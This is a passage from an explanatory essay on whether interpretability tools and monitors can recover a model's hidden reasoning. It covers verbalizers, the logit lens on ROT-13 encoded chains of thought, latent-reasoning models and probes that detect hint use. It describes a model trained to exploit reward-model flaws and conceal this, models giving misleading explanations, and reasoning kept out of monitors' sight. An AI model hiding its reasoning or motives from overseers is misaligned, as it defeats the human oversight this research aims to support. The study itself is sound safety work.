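A verbalizer that was taught the made-up facts before it was trained to read activations still scored zero. A linear probe reached 25%, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the activations contained some of the information. The comparison favours the probe, though, because it chose from at most ten possible answers and the verbalizers had to write the answer themselves.

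Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers' output often reflects their own knowledge, and that existing tests can't rule this out unless they control for that knowledge. Their experiments covered only question answering and predate Anthropic's autoencoders, so the results don't show that every verbalizer has this problem.

Anthropic's main auditing test has a related problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Those researchers then trained the model to exploit the flaws and hide this. AI agents with an autoencoder could discover this motive without access to the model's training data, and the autoencoder's training text didn't include the documents.

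But the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had some knowledge of the fictional study. Whether the information came from the verbalizer or the activations may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it does matter to a monitor that has to know whether the model was using that knowledge at a particular moment. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned individual flaws but never reward models, which is some evidence that the activations played a part.

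### Predicting a model that won't explain itself

A tool might also seem to reveal something hidden that we could have learned by asking the model. The benchmark *Pando* (2026) controls for this. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each case has ten facts, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower, and each rule uses one to four of them. The researchers trained some copies to explain their rule correctly, others to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant facts, and the rest to give no explanation.

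An AI agent saw ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's decisions on other cases.

| Information added to the ten cases | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
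| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself honestly. When it didn't, only relevance patching and gradients helped consistently. Both estimate how strongly each part of the input influences the decision. The logit lens converts activations into predictions of words, a sparse autoencoder splits them into simpler features, and circuit tracing looks for connections between such features.

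Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools had measured. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only about 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens's scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, so they reflected real information in the activations but not the decision.

Even the best tool gained only a small advantage from using the model's internals. A simple program that ignored them and took a vote among the possible rules that fit the ten cases scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, though it was given the form of the rules. On the hardest rules, every method had an accuracy of about 57% to 61%.

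Zhong and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders. They argue that a tool that struggles with such simple rules is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible, but the sparse autoencoders came from the original Gemma model, before it learned any of the rules, so they may have lacked features for them.

### Opaque tools and how to check them

One complaint about verbalizers is that interpretability tools are becoming as opaque as the models they are meant to explain. A linear probe can be wrong, but it can't invent details as a verbalizer can. An autoencoder that describes activations in text needs two additional language models, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which sentence. On this view, we should trust a tool less as it becomes more complex, unless we can validate it against known answers. We usually don't have known answers for questions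 such as whether a model is scheming.

Simple tools can mislead too. Someone who studied the weights of a small transformer thought it had learned to match opening and closing brackets, but a few test sentences suggested that it only detected the latest bracket. The important question is therefore whether a particular claim can be tested, for example by changing the model. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise evaluates each claim in a description separately.

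Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a claim about a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the autoencoder's description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference between the two results to the model's activations:

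h + α‖h‖ · (ĥ_edited − ĥ_original) / ‖ĥ_edited − ĥ_original‖,

where α sets the strength of the change. With a strong enough change, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, without affecting a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through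 Anthropic's public interface.

These interventions show that the reconstructor can turn words into activation changes with roughly the intended effect. They are weaker evidence that the original description was true. Sutter and colleagues found that a powerful non-linear map can make an intervention succeed even if the network doesn't use the proposed algorithm. Similarly, pushing the activations from "rabbit" towards "mouse" might make the model write about a mouse even if it hadn't been planning to write about a rabbit.

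A claim is easier to trust if it leads to a prediction that we can check without the tool. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to the other language long before the model used it, as though the model thought the user wasn't a native English speaker. So the researchers suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples. A claim that a model is secretly planning to deceive its developers may not give researchers anything similar to look up.

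## How much hidden reasoning do present tools recover?

The decoders in the previous section mostly had to name a single fact or predict a decision. To catch a model that is planning something, a monitor might need the steps between the question and the answer. Anyone can read the steps that the model writes down, so it matters how many steps the model can take without writing them down.

### How much can go unwritten

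Within a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. To answer where the dentist of Ann's boss grew up, a model must identify the boss, then the dentist, then the town. Because each lookup depends on the one before, a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of them in one pass. But if it writes "Ann's boss is Bob", its next forward pass can start from Bob.

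*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* measures this limit as the longest chain of simple operations with no readable step in between. Each operation combines at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three operations in a row, because a computer can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Adding 8,192 numbers in the same way takes only 13.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, activations that are d numbers wide, and S tokens of text:

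depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The 80-layer model from the section on costs has activations 8,192 numbers wide. If it reads 131,072 tokens, its depth is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the width would add only 320, while doubling the number of layers would double the total.

Models have grown much faster in size than in depth. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 is 27 times the size of the one-billion version but only 2.6 times as deep. Among open-weight models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues at the safety group Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000. Developers have mostly lengthened chains of reasoning by letting models write more.

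Most of the operations that make up the depth of 6,880 just add up sums, so the figure isn't a count of reasoning steps. It also doesn't limit how much a model can do in parallel. That may be how the meaningless filler in Baherwani and colleagues' experiment could help, since it gave the models more positions to compute at with almost no extra depth.

Opaque depth also depends on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes by repeatedly revising a whole block of tokens. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if we treat the intermediate states as unreadable, and 1.1 times if we treat them as readable.

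### Reading a single forward pass

Models can solve some maths problems within these limits without writing out their working. In a 2026 experiment, researchers tested whether verbalizers could reveal how. They used open-weight natural language autoencoders, the kind described in the previous section, for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to answer about 900 school competition problems immediately. The verbalizer then described a single activation from the last token before the answer, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. It had access to neither the problem nor the answer.

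A language model graded each description on seven points, including whether it contained the studied model's answer and method, the numbers it calculated along the way, and any mistake that would explain a wrong answer. Three of the five grades were "ambiguous", which meant the right content appeared somewhere among a lot of noise, "lax", which meant a reader could pick it out with reasonable confidence, and "strict", which meant it was clear.

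Qwen's descriptions were nearly useless. The other two models each got 45 of the 123 easiest problems right, with these results:

| What the description did | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| Singled that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Hinted at reasoning that could lead to it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
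| Read like a chain of reasoning | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

In one of the best cases, Gemma had to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The description contained the formula for a slope, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. But only 6% of the descriptions for Gemma's wrong answers, and 3% of those for Llama's, contained even a hint of a mistake that might have caused the error.

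In the most striking exception, the problem was to find the smallest n for which 2ⁿ − 1 and 2ⁿ + 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561, the composite number from an earlier section that passes the Fermat test for every base. The description suggested that Gemma was looking for the smallest Carmichael number. When the researchers corrected the description and applied the resulting change to Gemma's activations, Gemma answered 6.

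Two results cast doubt on this apparent reading of a hidden mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed the same mistake without seeing the description. Applying the activation change from one problem to another still corrected Gemma about 17% of the time, so almost any change might have worked.

The researchers also couldn't rule out that the verbalizer was guessing the problem and the answer, then inventing steps to connect them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote fake descriptions from the problem statements alone, and the best of ten fakes let the reconstructor recover the activation as well as the real description did. The evidence was clearer for an activation oracle for another model, Qwen3 8B, which was apparently solving the problems itself. Given the activations over the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions with the right answer just as often when Qwen3 had got the problem badly wrong.

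The reconstructions were too coarse to track details. One problem asked how many cans of soup you can buy for a dollar at 24 cents each. When the researchers varied the price, the average activation across all the prices was closer to the actual activation than the reconstruction was, for all three models. Gemma's descriptions still contained some information about the price, but Qwen's contained almost none.

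The researchers concluded that these verbalizers may be able to reveal reasoning within a single pass, but not reliably. A commenter suggested that Qwen's reconstructions were poor because the problems were too hard for it. The researchers checked 39 easy problems that Qwen had solved, and on 29 of them the average activation still beat the reconstruction. After correcting for one constant error, more than three-quarters of the reconstructions beat the average activation on the easiest problems. The commenter still thought that today's open-weight autoencoders aren't very useful, but hoped that more training would improve them.

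These results cover three particular tools and are only weak evidence that the reasoning is infeasible to decode. The models may not have reached an answer by the layer the verbalizer read, and many of the wrong answers may have been guesses with no reasoning behind them. The results do show that using more compute than the model did isn't enough to recover its reasoning. A 100-word description takes about 100 forward passes to generate, and these descriptions rarely recovered the reasoning from a single pass of the model.

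### Asking which word an activation resembles

A simpler decoder, the **logit lens**, needs no training. At the end of a forward pass, a language model compares its final activations with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The better the match, the more likely the model is to write that token. The logit lens does the same comparison early, with activations from a middle layer:

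scores = W · norm(h).

Here h is the list of activations, norm rescales it as the model would at the end, and W holds the stored lists. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "forty" with the list (1, 0) and "cat" with (0, 1), and the rescaled activations are (3, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, which the model's usual formula turns into probabilities of 88% and 12%, so the lens's top token is "forty".

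For the 70-billion-parameter model and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, one reading takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, or 1.5% of a forward pass. Reading all 80 layers takes about 1.2 forward passes, close to the equal-compute prediction, but produces only a list of likely words for each layer.

Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, used the lens on a model that reasoned in a cipher. They trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". Its final answers stayed in English. They then gave it 50 multi-step questions. For example, to name the capital of the first American spacewoman's home state, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California.

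The lens often showed the English word while the model was writing the coded one, most clearly around layer 58. To get a full transcript, Fang and Marks collected the lens's top word at each token and dropped the repeats. A small language model turned the result into readable paragraphs, and a larger one compared those with the true reasoning. The method did not require knowing the code, and it recovered much of the reasoning, especially when they kept only the lens's high-confidence words.

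Being able to read this model's activations without being able to read its text is encouraging, but ROT-13 is a weak test of the infeasibility claim. Anyone who recognises the code can undo it by hand, whereas the claim concerns networks that no fast method can decode. The model had also learned to reason in English long before Fang and Marks taught it the code with a light form of training. It could keep reasoning in English and translate at the end, which would leave English in the middle layers for the lens to detect. Fang and Marks point out that a code developed through reinforcement learning might be more complex and might not map neatly onto English.

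### Models that feed their activations back

In a **latent-reasoning model**, the steps never become text. The best-known example is COCONUT, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts the latent phase.
2. It takes the activations from its final layer and feeds them straight back in as the next input, where the next token would normally go.
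3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, often six.
4. A second marker ends the latent phase, and the model writes its answer as usual.

A single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits. An activation of 8,192 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold about 131,000 bits. A model that skips the text can therefore pass far more information between steps, and it needs fewer steps, which saves money. Skipping the text also removes the limit on depth. Six latent steps in the 80-layer model would have a depth of about 41,000, and a thousand steps would have a depth of nearly 7 million.

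Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, examined COCONUT and a similar design called CODI in models with up to about a billion parameters. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same answers with the latent steps removed entirely, while models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their reasoning to settle on an answer. So the latent steps may have contained no hidden reasoning to find on those puzzles. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise concluded that COCONUT's latent steps act mostly as placeholders, because disturbing them had little effect.

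The latent steps mattered for arithmetic, and the logit lens worked surprisingly well on them. One problem involved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. The lens's top readings across COCONUT's latent steps included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the lens's ten best readings at each step for a complete correct solution, allowing numbers to come from the question as well. When the small COCONUT model had answered correctly, they found one 93% of the time. The rate for the other three models was 65% to 71%. When they searched for solutions to unrelated problems instead, they found them at most 8% of the time, so chance matches can't explain most of these results. When the models had answered wrongly, they still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, which means that a model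 can represent the right steps and still give the wrong answer.

Because a monitor wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, Dilgren and Wiegreffe also guessed which sum had produced each number, changed one of the quantities in the question, and checked whether the number changed accordingly. For the small COCONUT model, they could verify a whole chain for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three such checks, and for 67% if it had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers. When they built COCONUT on a larger model, the rate fell by as much as 49 points.

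These are the best results so far for recovering a chain of hidden steps, but the models' latent reasoning was unusually easy to read. COCONUT first learns to write out its reasoning, and training then replaces the written steps with latent ones. CODI learns alongside a version that writes out its reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model that learned latent reasoning from the start might use nothing that resembles words. The chains they studied were also short. They report that *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used the lens to trace CODI's intermediate values and found them in tasks with fewer than three steps.

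### Catching a borrowed answer

A useful test for many monitors is whether they catch less when a model stops writing out its reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* tested this in August 2026 with four versions of a billion-parameter Llama model. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, one used CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, a variant of CODI with a decoder trained to turn each latent step back into text.

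The researchers added a correct hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted a model as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. They showed the monitor only the run with the hint. A correct hint makes the monitor's task harder, because a model that gives the right answer might have worked it out without the hint.

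At first, some of the models didn't use the hints. Hints lowered CODI's accuracy on maths problems from 56% to 31%. So the researchers trained every model to exploit hints, and during training they saved versions that relied on them to different degrees. By the end, hints raised accuracy by 29 to 74 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

The table gives average AUROC scores on familiar and new sets of questions. Guessing would score 50%. Each score on familiar sets is the score on new sets plus the reported drop.

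| Model and monitor | Maths, familiar | Maths, new | Common sense, familiar | Common sense, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, trained text monitor | 92% | 89% | 68% | 64% |
| Written reasoning, probe | 91% | 91% | 81% | 76% |
| CODI, text monitor with logit lens | 89% | 83% | 77% | 63% |
| CODI, probe | 90% | 87% | 91% | 74% |
| SIM-CoT, probe | 90% | 85% | 78% | 53% |

On maths, the monitors did almost as well with latent reasoning as with written reasoning. Written maths reasoning is easy to monitor because an answer taken from a hint tends to contradict it. When the model relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, a model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer, so the written reasoning was weaker evidence of whether it had used the hint. Translating the latent steps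 didn't help on these questions either. SIM-CoT's decoder turned nearly every step into a phrase that began with "People".

The probes did well partly because they read the activations at the answer, after the reasoning was over. They could detect that the model had used the hint without recovering any of its reasoning steps. That is enough to monitor for one specific behaviour using labelled examples, but not to find out what the model had been thinking. The SIM-CoT probe also did little better than guessing on new common-sense questions. The researchers had trained the behaviour into a small model, and a large model that developed it without such training might represent it differently.

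### Keep the reasoning in text, or learn to read the rest?

Many safety researchers want to keep models reasoning in text while they still depend on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, calls models that think in human language a unique opportunity for safety. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report the opaque depth of their models. Developers can calculate this depth before training, so they could rule out a design before spending money on it.

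The dispute became more urgent in September 2026, when news came out that OpenAI's Astra runs some of its layers more than once before writing each token. Kahn (2026) reports that some critics worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July.

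OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, so looping by itself needn't hide more reasoning than an ordinary larger model would. But a company can add loops much more easily than layers. Sheffield and colleagues think even a doubling of depth would equal years of growth under the usual designs.

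Loops might help a monitor, because if a model has learned to work with different numbers of loops, its state after each loop has to be close to something it could write. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies the logit lens after each loop of such a model. In a similar test on another small looped model, the predicted word stayed the same through every loop for more than 95% of tokens, so a monitor could concentrate on the rest. However, a monitor couldn't tell from a changed word why it changed, and a list of single words is much less informative than a written argument.

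An interpretability researcher who attended a July 2026 workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring thinks the field relies too much on text. Some participants wanted models to do all their thinking in writing, and some wanted to ban recurrent designs. The researcher argues that the first goal is unattainable because a model does a great deal of computation just to read the prompt. Developers adopted written reasoning because it made models better at hard tasks, and they may drop it if something else works better. Written reasoning can also misrepresent what the model did. Participants weren't very worried about this because current models are bad at hiding their reasoning. The researcher thought it strange to rely on that when everyone there expected rapid progress.

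The researcher would rather improve the tools for reading internal states, but has little confidence that the existing ones will be enough. The experiments above support that doubt. I think they also favour keeping reasoning in text for now, because a monitor without the transcript would today have only a few numbers, a probe's score, or an unreliable description.

But limiting opaque depth won't be enough to keep the chain of thought informative. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable if the model learned to write from human text, even if later training has turned it into gibberish. A model can therefore have a low opaque depth and still be hard to monitor. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.
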